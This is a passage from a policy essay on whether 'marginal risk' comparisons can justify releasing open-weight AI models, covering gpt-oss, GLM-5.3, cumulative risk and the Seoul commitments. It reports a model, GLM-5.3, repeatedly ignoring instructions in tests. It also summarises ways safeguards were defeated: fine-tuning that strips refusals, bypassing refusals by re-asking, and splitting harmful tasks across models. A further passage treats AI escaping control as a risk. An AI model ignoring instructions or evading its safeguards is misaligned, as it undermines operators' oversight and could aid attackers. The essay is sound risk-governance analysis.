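The release required the absolute argument that gpt-oss fell below the High capability threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group's published finding concerns only that threshold. OpenAI introduced its comparison with open models as an additional test, to be applied "even without reaching High capability". Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave the comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not intervene once the weights were out.

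Whether failing the extra test would have stopped the release is less clear. The Preparedness Framework does not prohibit releasing a model that is below High but well ahead of other open models, and OpenAI did not say what it would have done in that case. Mowshowitz approved of combining an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that failing either would have kept the weights private.

If the fine-tuned model had instead reached High and Kimi K2 had been just as capable, the marginal argument would have been the only justification for the release. It would hardly have been enough under OpenAI's framework. The High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so Kimi K2 would not have changed the rating. Section 4.3, the competitor clause, would have required OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than its competitor's, but OpenAI's experiment had just shown that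 further training removes almost all of gpt-oss's refusals.

OpenAI told METR that it rates models through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, available safeguards "and more". If its advisers had been undecided about whether gpt-oss was High, knowing that similar models from rivals were already available could still have made them more willing to rate it lower. Nothing published shows that this happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the numerical thresholds.

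### Too cautious, or a step in a ratchet

Ben Brooks thought OpenAI was being too careful. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, late August 2025), he argued that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. Meta had meanwhile delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. Brooks saw an unspoken consensus forming, under which companies would openly release only models that were already behind the frontier.

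Part of his objection is that predictions of catastrophe from open models were too speculative to justify restrictions. He argues that an estimate of risk should reflect how confident the estimators are, as well as how likely and severe the harm would be. A developer's control over its weights is also only one of many defences. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and security firms can repair software.

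The other part concerns dependence. If the best models are always closed, every business, researcher and public agency that needs them must rent them from a few firms, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". Users of an open model can inspect it for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs and keep their data to themselves. He counted more than 160,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

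Brooks does not want developers to publish everything. He accepts that nobody may be able to withdraw an open model whose dangers emerge late, and he would allow governments to require outside evaluation and a documented release decision. The gpt-oss release partly met that standard. But his claim that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages has held up poorly, since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks a year later. His demand for good evidence is still reasonable, but the evidence on cyberattacks is now much stronger.

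Mowshowitz had the opposite worry, that the next developer could use gpt-oss to justify its own release. OpenAI had published a smaller, cheaper and somewhat better model because it was not *too much* better than what already existed, and others could do the same. He added that OpenAI's restraint would achieve little if DeepSeek, Alibaba and others released better models anyway, so a rule against any improvement would have to bind the whole industry. Wallace and colleagues also recognised the danger and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps does not bring open models to High or Critical.

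Mowshowitz also pointed to an effect that OpenAI did not measure in its comparison. Because gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full, other developers can train their own models on its output. He expected Chinese companies to do so and considered this the main practical downside of the release. If he was right, gpt-oss would have helped others raise the baseline as well as becoming part of it.

### Later open releases

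OpenAI explained its reasoning publicly in unusual detail for an open release. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta provided no public assessment against its own safety framework when it published the weights of its Llama 4 models earlier in 2025. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer.

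It is unclear how many developers have since adopted OpenAI's two-part argument. Meta did not use the marginal-risk half when it announced Muse Spark Open.

Outsiders compared GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released under its Z.ai brand before GLM-5.3, with leading closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind models such as GPT-5.5 in capability, but far behind in safety. Such an evaluation can show what Zhipu added to the pool of open models, but not whether the company would have withheld a more dangerous one.

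## When a second release adds risk

Most marginal-risk clauses, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese open models, rest on the assumption that matching a rival's release leaves total risk about the same. The case for this assumption is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a misuser needs only one working tool. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without effective safeguards, a second one adds no risk, so R(B + m) equals R(B) in the notation used earlier. In that case, a developer that kept its weights private would give up customers and influence without protecting anyone.

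Uploading an exact copy of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to the site that already hosts it would put hardly anyone in more danger. A new model can add more risk because it differs from the models already available, and because some harms do not depend on anyone choosing which model to use.

According to Williams and colleagues, the assumption requires three judgements from the developer: whether the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are equivalent to the developer's, and whether weakening the developer's own protections would leave total risk about the same. Their brief is about lowering safeguards in general, and publishing weights is the extreme case.

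### Measuring a rival's capability

When a rival publishes its weights, a developer can test them almost as thoroughly as its own. Government testers examined published weights several times in 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it.

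How the models compared depended on the test. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind a weaker Anthropic model on the network. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put the model's cyber ability near Opus 4.6's, but its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. A developer that wants to call two models equal therefore has some choice of which test to cite.

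AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. For a developer considering a release, underestimating a rival's model is the safer mistake, because it makes the developer's own model seem to add more danger than it does. A developer that overestimates the rival's model may publish a capability that attackers did not yet have, believing that they did. Williams and colleagues worry about this second mistake, and think competitive pressure could make such misjudgements more likely.

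A closed rival is much harder to measure. In July 2026, the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which compared a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot with leading American ones. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that the testers used the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so a competitor with an ordinary account could not always tell whether a model was unable to do a task or had been stopped from doing it.

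Even good access does not let testers rule out danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same limit applies to comparisons between models. A claim of zero marginal risk requires showing that a new model has no dangerous ability that GLM-5.3 lacks, and tests cannot establish this, although they can establish that GLM-5.3 is able to carry out a certain attack. Supporters of marginal assessment can fairly answer that absolute risk is even harder to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and leave little data.

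### Comparing safeguards

A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards may adopt weaker ones while believing they are equivalent. This mistake is easy to make with a closed model, because outsiders cannot see all of its safeguards and two companies can reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

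With open weights the comparison is simpler, mostly because few safeguards remain to compare. Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch of GLM-5.3, report that Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the refusals remain. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

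Some developers filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and a quick test could miss this protection. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, considers filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights, although a user can still supply the missing information while running the model. Suppose a rival has filtered its data and a second developer has not. Both models might get the same score on general science and refuse the same requests, but an attacker who retrained them would get far more hazardous information from the second. The second developer has to retrain both models and test them again to find the difference.

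### Why a closed model is not an equivalent source

Suppose the rival's model is exactly as capable as the new one, but people can use it only through the rival's service. Someone who misuses it there leaves a record and may lose access at any time. Publishing the new model's weights would give that person the same capability permanently and in private.

Criminals value privacy, and Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that AI agents running on privately controlled models could help them at many stages of hacking, where no single task is the bottleneck. On this view, an open model can matter more to criminals than a stronger closed model they can't access.

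Misusers can still get some harmful capability out of a closed model despite its controls. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless-looking answers from well-guarded closed ones. In hazardous chemistry, this recovered about 40 per cent of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted closed one. A developer could cite this to argue that closed models already leak some of the capability it wants to release. But most of the gap remained, and the method needs an open model to train.

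An early open release would also give defenders less time. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It put the lag at four to seven months for the models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the months when Anthropic restricted the model. If another company had published equally capable weights in April and cited Mythos as the existing equivalent, those defenders would have had no head start.

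Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the world would have coped with the release of an open-weight Mythos in April. He had argued a few weeks earlier that it would have sped up a trend rather than caused a sudden jump in risk, because GLM-5.3's weights had been out for over a month with little public sign of major harm. On 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". His evidence concerns the total harm done by open cyber models. It supports a first release as much as a second, so it does not help show that a closed model and an open one are equivalent.

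Zhipu and Concordia's framework is inconsistent on this point. It recommends lighter measures for open models that are well below the closed frontier, and the most intensive evaluation for those that exceed it. But a model can be well below that frontier and still be the most dangerous one available to download. Elsewhere the framework makes a recommendation that is easier to defend, which is to set capability thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer has fewer ways to contain misuse. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu offered GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation.

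For an open release, an equivalent source has to be another model that anyone can download and whose dangerous abilities an attacker can bring out with about the same effort.

### Who knows of the first model and who can run it

Two such models may still pose more risk than one. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same after the second release: misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

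The invented novices from earlier, who succeed 2 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent with the best open model, illustrate the effect of awareness. Suppose only 60 per cent of them know of that model. Their average success rate is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 per cent. If a famous company then publishes a model of the same ability, and the share who know of at least one of the two rises to 80 per cent, the average becomes 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 per cent. The second release has added 1.2 percentage points, although a laboratory comparison of the two models would have found no difference.

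A supporter of marginal assessment could reply that everyone serious about cybercrime must already know about GLM-5.3, which is probably true of professionals. It is less certain for the untrained people described in many biological thresholds, who may use whichever model they have heard of. A model's biological capabilities may also not be publicly known.

How hard it is to switch from one model to another depends on the misuser. Zhang proposes describing misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A group with its own computing cluster could run either the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 or a much smaller model, while a person with one graphics processor could run only the smaller one. Zhipu and Concordia themselves argue that the computing power needed to run and retrain the largest open models concentrates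 the risk among well-resourced actors. If so, a developer that releases a smaller model with the same ability makes that ability available to people who could not use it before.

Price also matters, because a cheaper model lets attackers make more attempts. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices. V4-Pro was the weaker model on that network. A later model with GLM-5.2's ability at V4-Pro's price would seem to add no risk if evaluators compared only capability, but it would give attackers nearly 40 times as many attempts for the same money.

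These costs can fall without a second release, since ordinary users can download a version whose safeguards a more skilled team has already removed. Some attacks are already cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, using about $1,000 of computing. A criminal group that can afford this gains little from a cheaper model unless it wants to attack on a much larger scale.

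### Combinations and small leads

The condition that misusers gain nothing from combining two models has the most experimental evidence against it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested an attacker who divides a harmful task between two models. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

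In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded in at most about 3 per cent of cases alone, but together they succeeded in 43 per cent. Splitting the work into parts helped very little when one model did all of them, so the gain came from combining the models. Combinations also did better at producing explicit images, hacking scripts and simulated political manipulation. However, Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, did no better when paired with the weakest Claude model. The programming tasks were artificial, GPT-4 judged the answers, and all the models are now old. But a 2026 result from Kaunismaa and colleagues shows that a model with safeguards can still make a model without them more capable.

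These experiments are weaker evidence against a second open release than they first appear. The pairs worked because one model had the ability and the other did not refuse. If GLM-5.3 is already available with its refusals removed, a second open model with exactly the same abilities gives attackers no better partner for a closed model than they already have.

A second model adds risk if its strengths differ from those of the first. Suppose an attack has two steps. One open model succeeds at the first step 90 per cent of the time and at the second step 40 per cent of the time, and the other model has these rates reversed. Their average scores are identical, and each completes the attack 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of the time. An attacker who uses the better model at each step succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time.

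Supporters of marginal assessment can accept all this. R(B + m) is the risk in a world with both the old models and the new one, so it already includes whatever people can do by combining them. The mistake is to subtract one model's test score from the other's and call the difference marginal risk. When both models are open, a developer can do better by giving one group of testers the rival's model and another group both models. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers repeat such tests for as long as a model is in use, since each new model creates new combinations. However, a developer that gets a bad result after an open release can only warn people.

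Few second releases are exactly as capable as the first, and a small lead on a benchmark can make a larger difference over a whole attack. If an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent per step, it succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that a single failure ends the attempt. If the attacker can repeat failed steps, the lead matters less, and if both models fail at the same unavoidable step, it may not matter at all. Wallace and colleagues concluded from test scores that gpt-oss was likely to add only a small amount of biological risk, but those scores do not measure how much a small lead matters over a whole project.

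### Accidents and loss of control

Misuse risk can reach a point where another model adds little, because a misuser picks one tool and ignores the rest. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, which users don't choose. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer dangerous health advice, assist suicide attempts or worsen a user's mental illness. If a company weakens its protections against these harms because a rival has done so, more people are exposed to them.

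The total number of accidents grows only if exposure does. If everyone who adopts the new model would otherwise have used an equally unsafe one, the number may stay the same. But a company that publishes weights can't easily use this defence, because supporters of open release claim wider adoption as one of its main benefits. Most of these accidents are also far less severe than the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover, so although they count against the claim that total risk is unchanged, they don't necessarily bring a model near its threshold.

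Open weights make accidents harder to correct, because the companies that built products on the model have to adopt any repair themselves, and some never will. Zhipu and Concordia warn that if many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. A second model could reduce this risk, though, by spreading those products over more models.

Biosecurity offers a comparison. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low, though such work is strictly regulated. That judgment is plausible for theft, since a thief needs only one source, but less so for leaks, because each laboratory is another place where one can happen.

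The same applies to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The existence of one AI system does not make another any safer. If each of two systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent. With ten systems, it would be about 9.6 per cent.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real probabilities, and independence is a strong assumption. If two models share a flaw and fail in the same circumstances, the second adds less than a full percentage point. Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that escaped systems exchange code and strategies and become harder to control together. For open weights, it may also be better to count deployments than models, because thousands of operators can run the same model with different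 permissions and monitoring. A second release then adds risk to the extent that it leads to more deployments or less careful ones.

Zhipu and Concordia leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks for now, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release. That comparison covers only how to release one model, and does not show that two uncontrolled models are as safe as one. One reason to keep watching this risk is that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, according to AsiaOne. Ignoring instructions falls far short of loss of control, but each operator running downloaded weights would have to notice and stop such behaviour without Zhipu's help.

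### What defenders gain

A second release can also reduce risk if it helps defenders more than attackers. Zhipu argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that small teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced security tools, and that a few companies should not control that access. Fasano and colleagues, who criticised the model's weak safeguards, agreed that its capabilities could benefit defenders.

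A second model may help defenders even if it adds nothing for attackers who already have the first, because defenders may find it harder to use the first one instead. A hospital might have to keep its data on its own computers and follow purchasing rules that exclude Chinese software. An American open model of the same ability would be new and useful to that hospital. Criminals don't have to follow such rules. This is probably the best argument for a second release, because the conditions that Williams and colleagues question for misusers would fail more often for defenders.

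It is uncertain whether the benefit is large enough. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against all of them, and that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts, which suggested that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. In the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, the browser's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Another model that is good at finding flaws would not have removed that delay. Lambert replies that a working exploit is only one stage of an attack, so such experiments show less about real damage than they seem to.

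The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes estimates of how a release will change risk as complex and dependent on context, and a developer could easily misjudge the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer that hosts its model can offer the most dangerous functions to vetted defenders first and observe the results, whereas publishing the weights makes them available to hospitals and criminal groups on the same day.

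## Whether a marginal test can respect an intolerable-risk threshold

A developer could measure its model's marginal risk perfectly, find that it is small, and still help raise total risk to a level it would once have called intolerable. This can happen because each release changes the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Judging whether a marginal test fits the Seoul commitments therefore requires looking at the whole series of releases as well as each one.

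### Five releases of three points each

The invented novices from the earlier example succeed at a harmful task 2 per cent of the time without AI. Five developers now publish the weights of one model each, one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points. Each developer allows at most 5 points of uplift.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the best available before | Result with a moving baseline | Gain over no AI | Result with a fixed baseline |
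|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 points | Publish | 3 points | Publish |
| Second | 8% | 3 points | Publish | 6 points | Withhold |
| Third | 11% | 3 points | Publish | 9 points | Withhold |
| Fourth | 14% | 3 points | Publish | 12 points | Withhold |
| Fifth | 17% | 3 points | Publish | 15 points | Withhold |

With the moving baseline, no release comes close to the limit, yet the total gain reaches 15 percentage points, three times the limit for one model. If a thousand novices tried each year, 170 would succeed instead of 20. The fixed baseline stops the sequence at the second release, and developers who follow it cannot raise the success rate above 7 per cent.

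A developer can also get around a marginal limit by releasing a model in stages. Suppose the best open model gives novices a 5 per cent chance and a developer's new model gives them 13 per cent. If an 8-point increase exceeds the limit but a 4-point increase does not, the developer could publish a weakened version at 9 per cent, wait a while, and then publish the full model. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, raises this objection. Its author thinks a single developer could instead have a limit on how fast it adds risk, but had not seen anyone propose one. Even that would work badly with many developers, since ten companies that each add 1 per cent a month would together add about 10 per cent a month.

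The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warned of this problem in June 2025. It described "risk creep", in which several models each stay below the threshold for "net new" risk while the small increases compound. The Forum also objects that fixed baselines can handicap careful developers, and the example supports this. If the second developer ignores the fixed baseline and publishes its 8 per cent model, the third still has to keep its 11 per cent model private and may lose customers to the company that broke the rule.

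Williams and colleagues compare the slow route to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Each decision looks reasonable alone, and nobody is responsible for tracking the total. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list this build-up of risk as an unsolved problem. They class it as a failure to put known principles into practice, not as a scientific disagreement, and want standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations to work on it alongside developers.

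There is little evidence so far that marginal-risk clauses have caused such a build-up. Open models have become far more dangerous, but Zhipu, which has no framework on METR's list, didn't need a clause to release GLM-5.3. The clauses matter more for future decisions by companies that have frameworks.

### One careless release

Safety standards can also fall suddenly. Suppose the best open model gives novices a 5 per cent chance of success, and four signatories each have a finished model that would give them 14 per cent. All four keep their weights private, because publishing would add 9 percentage points. Then a company that, like DeepSeek, never signed publishes a model with the same 14 per cent figure. Each of the four signatories' models now adds nothing to the risk, so all four may publish. A fifth company with a 17 per cent model may publish too, since it adds only 3 points.

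With a fixed baseline, the careless release does just as much direct damage, because attackers can still download the 14 per cent model. But other developers cannot use that release to justify their own.

Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom in which the least responsible company sets the industry's standard and the others lower their protections at about the same time to avoid falling behind. Williams and colleagues consider this possible because competition is fierce, unless a government or regulator can step in.

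The threat to follow might deter a company from a careless release if it expects its rivals to copy the release and take away its advantage. Threats of retaliation sometimes hold agreements together, but they work best when both sides can cooperate again afterwards, whereas a developer that retaliates by publishing weights cannot take them back.

### Permission that runs in a circle

Developers may be able to justify a release even without a careless rival. Suppose the best open model is at 5 per cent and two developers each have a model at 11 per cent. Either model would add 6 percentage points, so neither developer may publish. But if each expects the other to publish soon and includes that release in its baseline, each concludes that its own model adds no risk, and both publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned about this in 2024, before any company had added a competitor clause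 of the current kind.

A rule that counts only published models would prevent this form of circularity, but two developers could still cite each other after both have published, as they could have under Meta's 2025 test of whether a scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* shows how much risk can go uncounted this way. The essay argues that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The commenter disagreed and imagined three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone and only a 10 per cent chance of making that system safe. If the first such system decides the outcome, the chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28 per cent. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4 per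 cent, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

The essay's author accepted that the original estimate was too simple, but the corrected figures make a stronger case against relying on a marginal test. Each of the three identical developers can say that it adds only 2.88 points to the risk from the other two, so all three pass a 5-point limit. Their contributions sum to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk that no developer counts as its own.

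### Three readings of the Seoul pledge

At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Suppose a signatory has a model that gives novices an 11 per cent chance of success, and no safeguard would survive the publication of its weights. The company's threshold is 5 percentage points of uplift, and an equally capable model is already public. Whether the company may publish depends on what kind of limit the threshold is.

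The threshold could be a ceiling on total risk, so that the success rate must not exceed 7 per cent, whatever the source. The rate is already 11 per cent, so the company cannot publish. But it also could not publish a weak model that gives novices a 3 per cent chance, because the total would be above the ceiling with or without it. A single reckless company could then block every open release by every signatory, which the signatories are very unlikely to have intended. This reading also fits the wording poorly, since paragraph II concerns risks "posed by a model or system", not the combined risk from all of them.

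The threshold could also be a ceiling on the risk attributable to one model. Other industries often set limits this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and an operator does not get a looser limit because another plant is badly run.

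On this second reading, the result depends on what "attributable" means. The company's model adds 9 points to what novices could do without AI, which is over the threshold, but nothing to what they can do with the public model. The larger figure fits ordinary usage better. If two unexploded bombs lie in the same field, each poses a risk, even though either one would be enough to kill someone who walked there. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also says it is usually better to set limits on the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. That is a good reason to subtract a baseline, but not necessarily to include other companies' AI models in it.

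Finally, the threshold could be whatever each company defines. The closing note in the AGORA copy lets companies choose what kind of threshold to set. The law firm Freshfields read the pledge this way, describing the thresholds as levels of risk that a company itself deems intolerable. Whether a marginal test can respect the threshold would then depend on the company. A rival's release would not bring a biological model below OpenAI's threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline, but it could have brought a model below the critical level in Meta's first framework.

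The text supports this last reading best, because the closing note gives companies the choice almost explicitly. But a company that is allowed to choose its threshold is not necessarily allowed to move it later. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, and Paragraph II asks companies to explain how they decided on them and to give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk.

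The drafters included a comparison with other models in their definition of frontier AI, which covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that an earlier version had "today's most advanced models", and that the change implies a frontier that moves as models improve. The provisions on thresholds contain no comparison with other models, which also suggests that the drafters did not intend one there.

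The clauses therefore differ in how well they fit the pledge. A company that writes a comparison into its threshold from the start, as Meta did in 2025, can say that its model never crossed the threshold. That keeps to the letter of the commitments, whether or not the threshold is a good one. A company that finds its model over the threshold and then relaxes its safeguards because of a rival is in a weaker position. It promised to proceed only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and a rival's release does not mitigate that risk. OpenAI's competitor clause requires that overall risk not rise meaningfully, but risk can stay level and still be far above the threshold.

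The matter remains disputed because some of the wording also supports the other side. Under paragraph I, companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model, and the models that attackers can already download are arguably part of that context. Paragraph II does not specify who "deems" a risk intolerable. In its announcement, the UK government interpreted the pledge strictly, saying that companies would explain how they will "ensure thresholds are not surpassed", but no court or agency is responsible for interpreting a voluntary commitment.

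### The price of holding back alone

The best argument for marginal-risk clauses is that a company may give up a lot by withholding a model and protect hardly anyone. In the example, the fifth developer withholds its 17 per cent model, which keeps the novices' success rate 3 points lower until someone else publishes an equivalent. If that takes four months and a thousand novices try each year, about ten fewer succeed. Ten could be a lot if the harm is severe, but the developer has lost customers and perhaps influence over how others build AI, and attackers still get the capability.

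Google DeepMind made a similar argument in the September 2025 version of its framework. Williams and colleagues quote the company as saying that adopting certain mitigations would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

Some protections may also be beyond the reach of any one company. Anthropic (2026) gave an example when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February. The research organisation RAND had described a level of weight security called SL5, which aims to stop high-priority operations by the most capable cyber attackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A strict promise to reach it might force Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided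 that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. On this view, admitting that a commitment depends on others is more honest than keeping an absolute one and quietly making it easy to meet.

The argument is much weaker when a company is deciding whether to publish weights. It may be unable to stop a determined government from stealing them, but it doesn't need a security agency's help to avoid publishing them.

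Restraint may also protect more people than the 3 points suggest if other companies imitate it. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, and it admits in the same announcement that its thresholds did much less than it had hoped to create agreement about the risks. But if one company's restraint can lead others to raise their standards, a calculation that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed will undervalue it.

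### A limit that a rival can lift

Critics also argue, more simply, that a limit is not absolute if a competitor can remove it. Companies need firm limits most when they are under pressure, and a rival's release is one of the most predictable kinds of pressure. Anthropic's commitment to delay development, for instance, ends when the company loses its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's chart of commitments omitted the most likely situation, in which there is a strong competitor with worse safety measures and no clear leader.

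The word "intolerable" is also a problem for a marginal test. If a company considers a 7 per cent success rate the most that anyone should accept, then 17 per cent is still unacceptable after a rival has raised the rate to 14 per cent. The further 3 points add to a risk that was already too high.

*marginal risk is bs* makes the moral point with a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If the laboratory learned that another was just as careless, hardly anyone would think this excused it. The essay also argues that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation, because developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a norm that lets each follow the others makes such an agreement harder to reach.

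Like the earlier example of the virus laboratories, this one fits accidents better than misuse. Williams and colleagues address this difficulty with a comparison similar to the case of the two merging fires. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that company had provided protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

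They do not attempt a full legal analysis, but they think AI companies could face similar claims. A company that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor would be especially vulnerable to such claims, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

The futility argument gives a company an understandable reason to abandon an absolute limit, but a limit with an exception for rivals is not absolute. A company that wants such an exception should say that its threshold depends on what others have released, and not describe the threshold as a line it will never cross.

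### Trains, trams and driverless shuttles

Comparative safety rules can work, as European transport shows. Under French law, a new metro or tram system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to existing ones. This principle, GAME, is close to the GAMAB rule mentioned earlier. STRMTG, the French state's technical agency for ski lifts and guided transport, explains in its guidance on applying the principle, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), that equivalence is meant to prevent safety from falling below a level determined in advance.

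A designer who wants to justify a new system by comparing it with an old one must therefore choose the old one carefully:

- It must have operated for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.
- The designer must also take account of how technical standards have changed since then.
- State inspectors must accept it as a reference.

STRMTG states that even exact equivalence to a system with unsatisfactory safety cannot justify putting a new one into service. GLM-5.3 would be a very poor reference system because it is only months old and its safeguards are easy to defeat. The weak safeguards that would disqualify it under the French rule make it useful to a developer with an availability clause.

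French designers may not take credit for accidents avoided when passengers switch from the roads to a new tram line. STRMTG excludes such gains because counting them would inevitably make future systems less safe. An AI developer claims a similar credit if it defends a risky model on the ground that people would otherwise use a riskier one.

The same principle now covers driverless passenger and freight services. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), designers may rely on comparison with an existing system only where there are no applicable regulations or recognised technical standards. An approved independent body assesses their choice of reference system. If no suitable reference exists, as with many innovations, designers must carry out a detailed risk analysis instead. Frontier AI models would probably fall into that category, because no earlier model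 has both a dangerous capability and a good safety record.

The comparison has limits. Both guides exclude deliberate acts such as vandalism, so they do not address the argument that a second open model adds little for an attacker who already has the first. They also put no ceiling on total risk. A city may open a tenth tram line that is as safe as the other nine, even if the total number of accidents rises. The rule does, however, stop anyone from using a badly run system in one city to justify building another like it.

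### Possible repairs

A dated baseline is the most direct remedy for the slow accumulation of risk, as the five releases show. Its main disadvantage is that once a careless company has broken the rule by publishing a 14 per cent model, the baseline still prevents others from publishing an 11 per cent one, which might add almost nothing for attackers and could help defenders. Developers could move the date forward every few years to allow for this, but each time they would accept as normal all the risk that had accumulated since the last date.

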